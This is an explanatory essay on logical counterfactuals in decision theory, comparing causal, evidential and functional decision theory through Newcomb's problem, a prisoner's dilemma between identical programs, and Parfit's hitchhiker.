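# Logical counterfactuals and impossible situations in decision theory

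## Why choosing involves actions that will not be taken

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options, given what it believes and wants. It usually recommends the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student deciding whether to study for an exam needs the chance of passing if he studies and the chance of passing if he does not. He will do only one of these things, but to compare them he must also evaluate the one he will not do.

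A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be the case if something false were true. In ordinary life, people easily reason with counterfactuals about their own actions. This becomes difficult when the agent's way of deciding is a fixed mathematical procedure, because "I do otherwise" may then be false in the same way that "2 + 2 = 5" is false. A conditional that starts from a logical or mathematical falsehood is called a logical counterfactual, and there is no agreed method for working out what follows from one.

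The simplest case is a computer program. Suppose a $1 bill and a $100 bill lie on a table, and a program must return the name of the bill that a robot arm will pick up. The program is a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same output, and on this input it returns "$100". To choose "$100", the program also has to score "$1", but it is unclear what that score measures, since the program never returns "$1" on this input.

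If the programmer has supplied a table of payoffs, the score for "$1" is the one listed in the table. Such a table treats the world as a function and the action as its input. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares this to playing a video game, where the player is outside the game and can try any button. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about cannot try every action in this way, because its output is a fact about that world and it has only one output. An onlooker can imagine putting a different program in the agent's place and watching what happens, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that this requires first separating the agent from the rest of the world, which is most of the difficulty.

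### Three things that rule an option out

In a deterministic world, yesterday's state and the laws of nature together settle which bill the arm picks up today, so they can rule out the $1. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls it somewhat confused to ask how such a world could have gone differently, since a rewound world would only play out the same way again. We can still describe a world in which the arm takes the $1, but Kment explains in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that such a world can't keep both the whole actual past and the actual laws. David Lewis proposed in 1979 to keep the past until just before the act and allow a small breach of the laws, a "miracle", that brings the other act about. Other philosophers keep the laws and let the past differ slightly all the way back. Either proposal gives a consistent description of the arm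 taking the $1.

If a function gives a certain output on a certain input, it does so of logical necessity. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares a world where the output differs to a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Even a miracle could not change the output. A cosmic ray might hit the robot arm and make it grab the $1, or someone might have installed another program, but in neither case does *this* program return "$1" on *this* input. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) accordingly locates the change that an agent must imagine in the logical output of its algorithm, not in the physical output of its hardware. Randomising does not make the missing option possible either, because if a program returns "toss a coin", that is its one output.

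The agent's own finished decision can also put an option out of reach. Someone who has settled on the $100, and knows it, gives probability zero to taking the $1. Probability theory defines the probability of an outcome given an act as

P(outcome and act) / P(act),

and only where P(act) is above zero. For an act she is certain she will not perform, the formula gives 0/0. This obstacle lies in what the agent knows, so it is absent while she is still undecided, whereas the physical and mathematical facts hold whether or not anyone has worked them out. It can still do damage. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who rates acts purely by such conditional probabilities and is certain, for whatever reason, that she will take the $1. She has no way to evaluate the $100, and so she takes the $1.

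Standard Bayesian theory gives every logical truth probability 1, so an ideal Bayesian who knows her own source code already knows what she will do. Real reasoners usually lack this certainty. Mathematicians, for example, can ask what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that reasoning from impossible suppositions is a technical difficulty rather than a philosophical disaster. But the mathematicians do not yet know which supposition is impossible, and the problem is harder for an agent that does.

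### If false, then anything

The material conditional is the simplest candidate from logic for the "if" used in choosing. It is false only when its if-clause is true and its then-clause is false, so whenever the if-clause is false, the conditional is true whatever follows the "then". Suppose a father promises his child, "If you come top of the class, I'll buy you a bicycle," and the child comes third. Read as a material conditional, the promise is kept whether or not he buys the bicycle, and it would have been kept whatever gift he had promised.

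That makes it useless for choosing. Since the program returns "$100", it is true in this sense that if the program returns "$1", it gains a million dollars, and also that if it returns "$1", the building burns down. If a program rated its options by whichever of these statements it derived first, the ratings would depend on the order of derivation rather than on what each option would lead to.

The principle of explosion, a rule of classical logic, leads to the same conclusion because it allows anything to be derived from a contradiction. Suppose a passer-by believes two signs on a shop door, one stating that the shop opens on Sundays and the other that it does not. From the first sign, he can infer that either the shop opens on Sundays or the Moon is made of cheese, because an "or" statement needs only one true half. The second sign rules out the half about Sundays, so he can conclude that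 the Moon is made of cheese. Similarly, anyone who adds "this program returns $1" to a body of mathematics that proves it returns $100 introduces a contradiction, and can then derive any payoff for returning $1.

People can judge counterfactuals about an unstruck match, a stock example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) discusses. They can tell that "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true of a dry match in an ordinary room and that "If I had struck this match, it would have sung" is false, even though nobody struck it. To evaluate these sentences, we hold most of the world fixed, including the oxygen and the dryness of the match, and change what the striking requires. It is hard to state which facts to hold fixed. We cannot keep every fact except that the match was not struck, because one of the remaining facts is that it did not light.

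On the most popular account, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, a counterfactual is true when its then-clause holds in the closest possible worlds where its if-clause holds. This works for an option that only the past and the laws of nature rule out, because there are possible worlds where the agent takes it. If mathematics rules the option out, there are no such worlds, and the account counts every counterfactual with that if-clause as true, however absurd its then-clause. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether to accept this result for counterpossibles, the counterfactuals whose if-clause could not have been true.

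### Newcomb's problem

Nobody doubts which of the two bills on the table to take, so the puzzle there is only how to justify the choice. It can cost the agent money when someone else acts on a forecast of what the agent will do. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing, and left it empty if she expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, but not what the predictor forecast.

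| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that, once learned of, would be the best news. It therefore weights each outcome by its probability given the act:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
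- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

EDT favors one-boxing by a wide margin, and would still favor it with a much less accurate predictor. With these sums, the two options have equal expected value when the predictor is 50.05 percent accurate, and EDT leaves the $1,000 behind at any higher accuracy.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The boxes are already packed, so nothing the agent does now can alter the chance that the million is there. Call that chance *p*:

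- One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000.
- Two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever *p* is, and the predictor's 99 percent never enters the comparison.

EDT reads the "if" in "if I take one box" as learning that I take one box, while CDT reads it as intervening to make me take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with the $1 and $100 bills. If we learned that a sensible person had picked up the $1, we would suspect that she had a reason, such as a strange man nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had picked up the $1 in the actual circumstances, she would have ended up with less money.

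Two-boxers have an argument that doesn't use probabilities. As Kment explains it, an agent who could see inside the opaque box would want both boxes whatever she saw, so she may as well defer now to that better-informed self. One-boxers reply that they end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and some add that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, even though one-boxing is still a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, not to how the agent decides, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

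Critics of causal decision theory (CDT) object to the counterfactual it uses in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is perfect and someone asks a two-boxer who got $1,000 what would have happened if he had taken only the opaque box. He assumes the box would still have been empty and answers that he would have left with nothing. But that scenario requires a perfect predictor to have made a mistake. Defenders of CDT accept this because the contents of the box do not depend causally on the choice, even when the prediction is perfect.

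Determinism can cause similar trouble even without a predictor. In a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed and analysed by Kment, you are certain that the world is deterministic and must either raise your arm or keep it down. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guarantees that you keep it down. Raising the arm pays $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false; keeping it down pays $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Given determinism, if you raise the arm, P is false and you lose $1, and if you keep it down, P is true and you gain $1. Yet CDT in its usual form holds the past fixed across both options, so raising the arm comes out $9 better whether P is true or false, and CDT recommends the sure loss. Kment and Ahmed both think the arm should stay down. So even the mildest way of ruling out an option, by the past and the laws, can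 matter to a choice when the payoffs depend on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses the output that would be best if its decision procedure returned that output wherever the procedure is run or predicted. In Newcomb's problem, the agent therefore supposes that the prediction varies with its choice, and it takes one box because it expects $990,000 from doing so and $11,000 from taking both. To make this comparison, the agent must suppose that its own fixed procedure returns something it does not return. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions.

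### Two questions

An agent can also choose a policy, which gives a response to every observation it might receive, including ones it never receives. In updateless choice, the agent chooses the policy that looks best before it observes anything, and keeps to it afterwards.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difference with a card game. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is High, which he has every incentive to do honestly, and Alice pays *p*² dollars. If the card is Low, she is tempted to show it, because Bob will say zero and she will pay nothing. But Bob is good at working out how Alice thinks. If she is someone who shows Low cards, he will infer that a hidden card is High, and she will pay $1 whenever she draws a High card. That policy costs her 50 cents a game on average, while hiding every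 card keeps Bob's probability at one half and costs her 25 cents. An updateless Alice therefore hides a Low card, even though showing it would save her 25 cents, because the policy of hiding every card reduces what she pays on a High card from $1 to 25 cents.

In the card game, chance kept the High card from coming up. An agent's own plan can also prevent a situation from occurring, for instance when a predictor foresees how the agent would respond to it and therefore never brings it about. The plan then includes a response that it guarantees will never be carried out. One question is whether a response to a situation that never occurs can properly matter to what an agent should do.

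The other question is how to work out what would follow if a fixed procedure gave an output that it does not give. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* reported in 2015 that there was no fully satisfactory formalisation of logical counterfactuals, and Demski and Garrabrant still listed them as a major open problem in 2019. Answering one question does not answer the other. Alice can be sure that her handling of the High card matters because Bob can work it out, and still have no method for calculating what would follow if her procedure had told her to show the Low card.

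## Two identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma

Newcomb's problem involves an unusually good predictor, but the same conflict can arise between two copies of one program. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider two identical deterministic programs that play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player must cooperate or defect without knowing the other's move. Each program knows that the other is identical to it, and each cares only about its own payoff:

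| | Other program cooperates | Other program defects |
|---|---|---|
| This program cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| This program defects | 3 | 1 |

Neither program's move has any causal effect on the other's. CDT therefore treats the chance that the other program cooperates as a fixed number *p*, which is the same whatever this program does:

- Cooperating: *p* × 2 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 2*p*.
- Defecting: *p* × 3 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 2*p* + 1.

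Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating, whatever *p* is. If both programs follow CDT, both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. The other player's cooperation corresponds to the million in the opaque box, and the extra payoff of 1 for defecting to the $1,000 in the transparent one.

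Soares and Fallenstein object that two of the four outcomes in the table cannot occur. Both programs are the same fixed function with the same input, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. Mutual cooperation gives each program 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, so cooperation is better. CDT chooses defection because it changes one program's move while holding the other's fixed, and so considers cases where identical programs do different things.

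### What each theory supposes

FDT recommends cooperation, and its formal rule looks much like that of CDT. Both rules, as Yudkowsky and Soares write them, start from a probability distribution P, which contains the agent's beliefs, and a graph G, whose arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it. They also use an operation called "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To do(variable = value) is to set that variable to that value, follow the arrows leading out of it, recompute whatever they reach, and leave everything else alone. If V is the agent's utility, E is an expected value and *x* is what the agent has observed, the rules are:

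- CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[V | do(act = *a*), observation = *x*].
- FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)].

An agent following FDT considers each of its possible outputs in turn. For each one, it supposes that its decision function returns that output, given its present beliefs and observations, and updates whatever depends on the output in its model of the situation. It then returns the output with the highest expected payoff.

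A program following CDT evaluates each option by varying its own act while holding the other program's move fixed, whereas one following FDT varies the output of the function they both compute, which changes both moves.

FDT(P, G, *x*) appears inside the rule that defines it, but this is harmless. The program needs a variable that stands for its own output, and it can have one before the variable's value is computed. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s how to write programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

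A more serious problem is that Yudkowsky and Soares's rule requires a graph that already shows what depends on the function's output. They first consider an operator called "true", which would take any mathematical sentence and update the agent's beliefs to a scenario where that sentence holds. It could give, for example, the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define such an operator, so they rely on the graph instead. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats FDT as a version of CDT that chooses a decision rule instead of an act and uses a logical notion of causality. It also concludes that something like a formal theory of logical causality is still missing. Supposing that the agent runs a different program would not help, because we would still have to work out what its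 copy does in that case.

### Two calculators

The case for cooperation depends on letting the other program's move vary along with one's own. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by comparing the programs to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, we can be fairly sure that the other will too, even if it has a different design. The calculators agree because both compute the same function, although neither influences the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. A fault in one calculator could make the answers differ, so unreliability weakens the link but does not remove it.

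A shared history could explain the agreement, since any two calculators on Earth probably owe their existence to many of the same events. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes roughly this approach to agents. It traces similarities between their policies to common causes, and an agent's uncertainty about those causes links its beliefs about itself to its beliefs about the others. Yudkowsky and Soares think the link can exist without a common cause. If humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still agree.

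FDT counts causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator shows. If it had shown something else, she would have written something else. But if her calculator and another in Tokyo are both pink, their colours don't depend on each other. If she had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. FDT's suppositions preserve the link between the two calculators' answers but not the match between their colours.

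### Putting the function in the graph

In a causal graph of the two programs, one arrow runs from each program's move to the payoff, and nothing connects the moves. Soares and Fallenstein add a node for the output of the function that both programs compute, with an arrow to each move. The program can then choose as follows:

1. Set the function's node to "cooperate". Both moves become "cooperate", and the payoff is 2.
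2. Set the node to "defect". Both moves become "defect", and the payoff is 1.
3. Return the output with the higher payoff, which is "cooperate".

This graph was easy to draw because the story states that the programs are identical. A program that had to draw it from its own knowledge of the world would have to find its copies. It might represent the other player only as a collection of transistors, and would need to work out which algorithm they carry out. The copy might be written in another programming language, or its code might be deliberately scrambled. No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* mentions that researchers have managed something vaguely similar in restricted settings, but the general task remains open.

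Many players that resemble the program are not exact copies. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who makes the same move as the program 80 percent of the time and the opposite move otherwise. The graph then needs another node, for the random element that decides whether the opponent matches. With that node in place, the sums are:

- Cooperating: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6.
- Defecting: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

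Cooperation still has the higher expected payoff, though by a smaller margin than against an exact copy. With these payoffs, the two moves are equally good at a match rate of 75 percent, and below that FDT recommends defecting. CDT recommends defecting at every rate, because it uses the same *p* whichever move the program makes.

The calculation is simple because the 80 percent figure is given in the story and the opponent is defined by reference to the program. An actual near-copy would have its own code, which might not refer to the program. Even a perfect method for finding exact copies would not show how often a near-copy's move matches the program's.

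There is also no rule for which other mathematical facts should change when the function's node changes. An algorithm that copies the program's answer should clearly change with it. It is less clear whether the answer should change for a player who has read half of the program's code and guessed the rest, or who uses a method that merely tends to give the same answers. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic a deterministic algorithm would violate by returning something it doesn't return, and how that violation would affect other algorithms. They are not sure that these questions are meaningful. Their other method needs no graph and searches for proofs of what follows from each output, but it also has difficulties.

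Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful. An agent doesn't have to work out everything that would follow if mathematics were different, only things like how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's function had a different output. People already do this fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them. This is some reason to think a workable method exists, though it doesn't show what the method is.

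The graph may also depend on what the agent has learned, not just on how the world is. *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* describes two players who each get 10 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Player 1 will in fact choose A. If player 2 learns only that both players will make the same choice, she lets player 1's choice vary with her own when she compares her options. If she learns instead that player 1 will choose A, she treats that choice as fixed. She picks A either way, and player 1 and the game are the same in both versions. So a complete physical description of player 1 would not be enough to determine whether the graph should have an arrow from player 2's function to player 1's choice.

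### A world with holes

We can avoid setting a node to a value it doesn't have. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* uses "world models with holes", which describe a world but leave out how one agent decides. To apply this idea to the two programs, we remove every instance of the program from the world, which leaves a payoff table and two empty slots for moves. We then put the same move in both slots and look up the payoff. Cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1.

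Trying "defect" creates no contradiction, because the program that returns "cooperate" has been cut out. A perfect predictor can be handled the same way, because the copy of the agent that she uses for her forecast is another instance to cut out.

It is difficult to decide what counts as an instance of the program, because equivalence, the obvious criterion, is too broad. In the sense that mathematicians use for computations, "6288 + 1048" is equivalent to "7336" because one reduces to the other, and a program that returns "No" is likewise equivalent to the word "No". A slip of paper with "No" written on it would then count as an instance of the program, as would every other "No" that anyone said or wrote. When the program evaluated answering "Yes", it would have to suppose that all of them changed to "Yes" as well.

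So equivalence lets in far too much, and it probably leaves out too much as well. An opponent who matches the program 80 percent of the time is not equivalent to it, and so would be treated as a fixed part of the world. A better test would have to depend on *why* two things are equivalent, so that it could count a copy that works out the answer and exclude a slip of paper that happens to show it. Comparing the options is easy once the right holes have been found, but finding them is as hard as drawing the right arrows.

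### Alice and the end of poverty

A case in Pruss's *Action-guiding counterfactuals* (April 2026) shows what can go wrong if we keep the wrong links in place. Pruss imagines a woman, Alice, who by nature never lies and knows everything about human affairs, but has no significant power over them except by answering questions. Someone asks her whether there is poverty among humans. She reasons that she can't be wrong and can't lie, so if she said there was no poverty, there would be none. That would be much better than the present situation, so she says that there is no poverty.

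This is absurd, but it follows from a plausible rule. If one thing entails another, and the first could be either true or false, then the second would be true if the first were. Alice's saying that there is no poverty entails that there is none. She *could* say it, since she does in possible worlds where nobody is poor. Her case therefore doesn't depend on an impossible if-clause.

The argument for cooperation is that the program's copy can't differ from it, so if it cooperates, the copy will too. Alice's reasoning is similar: the facts can't differ from her answer, so if she denies poverty, there will be none. If cooperation were justified just because unequal moves can't occur, Alice's denial would be justified just because she can't give a false answer. Defenders of cooperation need a further reason to treat the two cases differently.

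Under FDT, Alice is like the scribe in Paris, whose writing depends on the calculator. If the scribe wrote a different number, the calculator would still show the old one. Similarly, Alice's answer depends on whether there is poverty, but poverty doesn't depend on her answer, and nobody has predicted her answer and arranged human affairs to fit it. In the graph, arrows run from poverty to her knowledge and from her knowledge to her answer. Setting the output of her decision function to "There is no poverty" therefore changes what she says but not whether there is poverty.

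Yudkowsky and Soares use the same reasoning in the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, so smokers get cancer more often. Their graph has no arrow from the agent's function to cancer, because the cancer doesn't depend on what the function returns. FDT therefore recommends smoking to someone who enjoys it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a defence of CDT, concludes that FDT should also recommend smoking if the lesion affects the decision rule itself, because what other people with the same rule decide makes no difference to the smoker.

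FDT thus gives the right answer about Alice, but only by supposing that she says something false, which her nature makes impossible. It breaks the necessary link between what Alice says and the truth, but keeps the one between the two programs' outputs. The definition of subjunctive dependence is supposed to justify this difference, because the programs compute the same function. But we can also treat the state of the world as a process that answers "yes" if there is poverty and "no" if there isn't. Its answers match Alice's in every possible world, at least as reliably as one calculator's answers match another's. If matching outputs were enough, the state of the world would count as a copy of Alice, much as the slip of paper counted as an instance of the program.

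To exclude poverty, FDT has to require that the match holds *because* the other process runs or models the agent's own procedure. The copy and Newcomb's predictor meet this requirement, but poverty does not. This principled distinction explains why we should treat the cases differently, but an agent could not yet apply it to an unfamiliar case, since Yudkowsky and Soares take the arrows as given. They call working out the arrows from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

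Pruss looks for a solution within causal decision theory. He suggests that when Alice deliberates, she should hold fixed the facts that her choice can't affect, including that there is poverty. But her choice doesn't seem to affect her honesty or her knowledge either, and if she holds all three fixed while supposing that she denies there is poverty, she gets a contradiction. Pruss considers ranking the facts so that she gives up those about her character first, but he worries that this is ad hoc. FDT gives a better reason for such a ranking. Its suppositions are about the agent's own function, so it makes sense to give up her honesty before the facts she is reporting.

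That motive doesn't help with Pruss's second puzzle, in which someone asks Alice whether she can lie. The relevant facts are all about her own nature, so there is no obvious reason to hold any of them fixed. If her function returned "I can lie", she might be lying, or she might be a different sort of person who was telling the truth. Deciding between these requires a rule for how a change in one of the function's outputs affects the rest of the function, and FDT has no such rule.

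### Correlation without control

Causal decision theorists agree that Alice should report the poverty, and they think the program should defect for the same reason, which is that one event can be excellent evidence for another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the view that a good decision aims at a good outcome, not merely at signs of one. If the program cooperates, that is conclusive evidence that its copy cooperates, but on this view cooperating gives the program no control over what the copy does.

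Causal theorists think that a program that cooperates because its copy will cooperate too is confusing a sign of success with a means to it. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* gives an example of a similar mistake, although it goes on to reject CDT. Suppose nine out of ten people whose palms promise good fortune do well in life, and someone therefore has surgery to improve his palm. Lewis called the uncooperative move "ratting" because he considered it rational, though he admitted that this was controversial.

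Supporters of FDT reply that a palm doesn't compute anyone's future, whereas the copy computes exactly what the program computes. They don't claim that a signal passes between the two. *notes on can you control the past* even denies that the person deciding controls the other instance. It says that the algorithm both instances follow does, and that a person is a longer calculation than that algorithm. This makes the claim less strange, but a causal theorist can reply that a person choosing what to do needs to know what *she* controls.

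The two sides also disagree about what to hold fixed. The causal theorist's best argument is that defecting yields 1 more whatever the other program does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this comparison changes the program's act while holding the output of its function fixed. They liken it to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. If we instead hold fixed that the two programs act alike, switching from cooperation to defection lowers the payoff by 1. So the causal theorist's argument assumes that CDT is right about what to hold fixed.

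Cooperators get 2 each and defectors only 1, but causal decision theorists give the same reply here as they give to one-boxers in Newcomb's problem, which is that a choice can be irrational even if the people who make it end up richer. Schwarz takes this view in *On Functional Decision Theory* when he discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* challenges this position with a case in which CDT's recommendation depends on when the program decides. Suppose a program that follows CDT learns that someone is about to copy it and make it play against the copy. If it can rewrite its own code before the copying, CDT recommends turning itself into a cooperator, because this will cause both programs to cooperate and give it a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If it can rewrite its code only after the copying, CDT recommends leaving the code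 alone, because a rewrite would no longer affect the other program. The program's goals are the same at both times, and its copy faces the same choice and will make it in the same way.

Soares and Fallenstein think this shows a flaw in CDT. Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that rational advice can change over time in this way. They can say that the program loses some causal influence when it is copied, because one rewrite could cause two acts of cooperation before the copying but only one afterwards.

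Suppose an outsider can reprogram just one of two cooperating copies after the copying, and she wants that copy to score as highly as possible. Under both theories, she should make it defect. The other copy isn't computing her decision, so it will go on cooperating, and the reprogrammed copy will get 3 instead of 2.

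## Parfit's hitchhiker: predicting behaviour in a town never reached

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, the decision that matters may never arise, whereas both programs in the prisoner's dilemma make a move. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert. She offers to take him to town if he will withdraw $100 there and give it to her, but she will have no way to make him pay once they arrive. She is a perfect predictor and rescues only travellers who will pay. The traveller cares only about his life and his money.

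Once the traveller is in town, paying gains him nothing, so under CDT he keeps the $100. He also keeps it under EDT, because he already knows that he is safe, and paying would only be evidence of a loss. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a traveller who follows either theory and can foresee this cannot honestly promise to pay. The driver therefore leaves him to die. Under FDT he pays, because the driver's forecast depends on the same function as his behaviour in town.

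Yudkowsky and Soares use a fallible driver, who detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. She charges $1,000, and dying is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. If she misjudges payers as often as refusers, the two policies compare as follows:

- Paying in town: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990.
- Refusing in town: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

A traveller who could bind himself in advance would bind himself to pay. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Chris Leong reports a consensus on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, that the traveller should pay even if he hasn't bound himself. Leong noticed that if the driver is a perfect predictor, it becomes hard to say what she predicts.

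### A contradiction in town

Take a traveller whose procedure never pays. To decide whether to rescue him, the driver needs to know what he would do in town, so she supposes that he is there:

1. He is in town, and she brings only people who she predicts will pay.
2. Her predictions are never wrong, so he pays.
3. His procedure never pays, so he does not pay.

She can now derive any statement about him by the principle of explosion, including both "he pays" and "he refuses". She therefore can't predict his behaviour by working out what follows from his being in town. Yet it seems obvious what sort of traveller he is and that she will leave him behind.

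A traveller who pays can be in town without contradiction. *A Short Note on UDT*, Leong's sequel, calls a situation "conditionally consistent" if some agents can be in it and others cannot. The town is such a situation, because a traveller who would not pay once there cannot get there.

The contradiction arises only if we still suppose that the driver predicts perfectly. If a helicopter had dropped the refuser in town, he could be there without anyone having made a false prediction. But then he would owe the driver nothing, and she could not learn from what he did with his $100 whether he would pay for a rescue.

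A driver who can detect lies may still need to predict what the traveller would do in town. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, she judges whether his promise is honest, which is a fact about him in the desert. That is enough if people always keep the promises they honestly make. But a traveller might promise sincerely and change his mind at the cash machine, and a driver who is never wrong has to foresee that too.

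### A driver who is almost never wrong

One answer is to give the driver a tiny error rate. In Leong's version, someone draws a random number from 1 to 10,000. If it is 1, the driver takes the traveller whether or not he would pay, and otherwise she predicts perfectly. Suppose the number is 120 and the traveller would refuse to pay. She leaves him, but we can imagine without contradiction that the number was 1 and that he reached town and kept his money.

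The change makes almost no difference to which policy is better. With a fee of $100 and death again equal to a loss of $1,000,000, a payer always gets a lift and loses $100. A refuser gets a free lift once in 10,000 times and dies otherwise, for an average loss of $999,900. As the error rate shrinks to zero, his average loss rises to $1,000,000 and the payer's stays at $100. If the driver misjudged payers and refusers equally often, paying would still be better as long as her accuracy was above about 50.0025 percent.

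Nobody expects to meet a perfect predictor. *Perfect Predictor*, an encyclopedia entry that Leong started, suggests imagining a predictor who has a program's source code and knows what input it will receive. A hardware fault or a hacker could still make her forecast wrong, but she would be close enough to perfect for the idealisation to be useful. This might suggest that "perfect" should always be read as "almost perfect".

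Leong objects that an agent may reasonably want to treat perfect and fallible drivers differently. Suppose a traveller pays drivers who are never wrong but cheats any driver who might be, hoping to be one of the few she misjudges. A perfect driver who followed the proposal would imagine herself as slightly fallible and predict that the traveller, knowing this, would keep his money. She would leave him in the desert, but her forecast would be wrong, because he would have paid a perfect driver. If she met a traveller with the opposite habit, she would take him to town and get nothing.

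A comment under *decision theory with f ed up reference classes* replies to Leong that an agent who might face the problem, and could rewrite itself, would make itself pay whether or not the driver was perfect. This is a good reason for a sensible traveller to treat both drivers alike. But the driver must also predict what travellers who are not sensible will do, and the tiny error rate gives the wrong prediction for some of them.

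We could repair the proposal by having the imagined traveller *believe* that the driver predicts perfectly, even though she has just made an error in the imagined case. The error then only gets him into town. The forecast depends on how he responds to what he sees and believes, which suggests that we could do without the error.

### Looking for the contradiction

Leong also considers a driver who predicts whether the traveller can consistently be in town, and takes him only if he can. The driver correctly leaves a traveller who would refuse to pay, because his being in town would contradict the rules of the problem, and takes one who would pay, because his being there would not.

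It is hard to say what the driver has detected about the refuser. If he commits to not paying in an impossible situation, he seems to have committed to nothing. He might instead commit to making the situation impossible, but if he is ever in it, it must be possible. Contradictory situations are also all logically equivalent, since everything is true in each of them. Suppose the driver leaves a bottle of water for refusers who would only walk away in town, but not for those who would also steal her car. Neither sort can consistently be in town, so she cannot tell them apart by what they would do there.

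The test is also circular. To derive a contradiction from the refuser's being in town, the driver needs the premise that he doesn't pay there. Because he never arrives, that premise must be a fact about his decision procedure rather than a record of what he does in town. Once she knows that fact, she can drive away without deriving a contradiction.

### Asking about an input

Leong's own solution is that the driver predicts what the traveller's procedure returns on an input that represents being in town. We can't sensibly ask what a refuser does in a situation that contradicts his existence there, but we can ask how he responds to a series of observations. Any real agent responds to an input somehow, even if it does nothing or crashes. In outline, the method works like this:

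1. List the observations that a traveller could have. He may be in the desert at the start, or he may have been in the desert and now be in town, or he may have been in the desert and still be there. Each entry also contains the rules of the problem, as though an oracle had told him them.
2. Label the entries 1, 2 and 3. For some travellers, the situation that entry 2 describes is contradictory, but the number 2 is not.
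3. Treat the traveller's procedure as a function that takes a label and returns an act.
4. Have the driver work out what the function returns on 2, and give the traveller a lift if it returns "pay".

If the traveller would pay, this forecast matches what he later does, and if he would refuse, it explains why he never reaches the town. The driver with the bottle of water can now distinguish the thief from the man who walks away, because their procedures return different acts on the same input. The method also works for the traveller who cheats fallible drivers, because the rules of the problem are part of the input and he can respond differently when the driver is different.

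Leong first thought this idea was new, then found that updateless decision theory (UDT) already worked in much the same way. UDT chooses a policy, which specifies an output even for inputs the agent could not consistently receive. Leong's contribution was to explain why the policy must cover those inputs.

The method requires a full description of the input. Suppose a traveller will pay only if it is sunny when he arrives. "You are in town" then covers many inputs with different outputs, so the driver has to know which one she is asking about. Leong accepts that in such cases the description must include details that would normally seem irrelevant.

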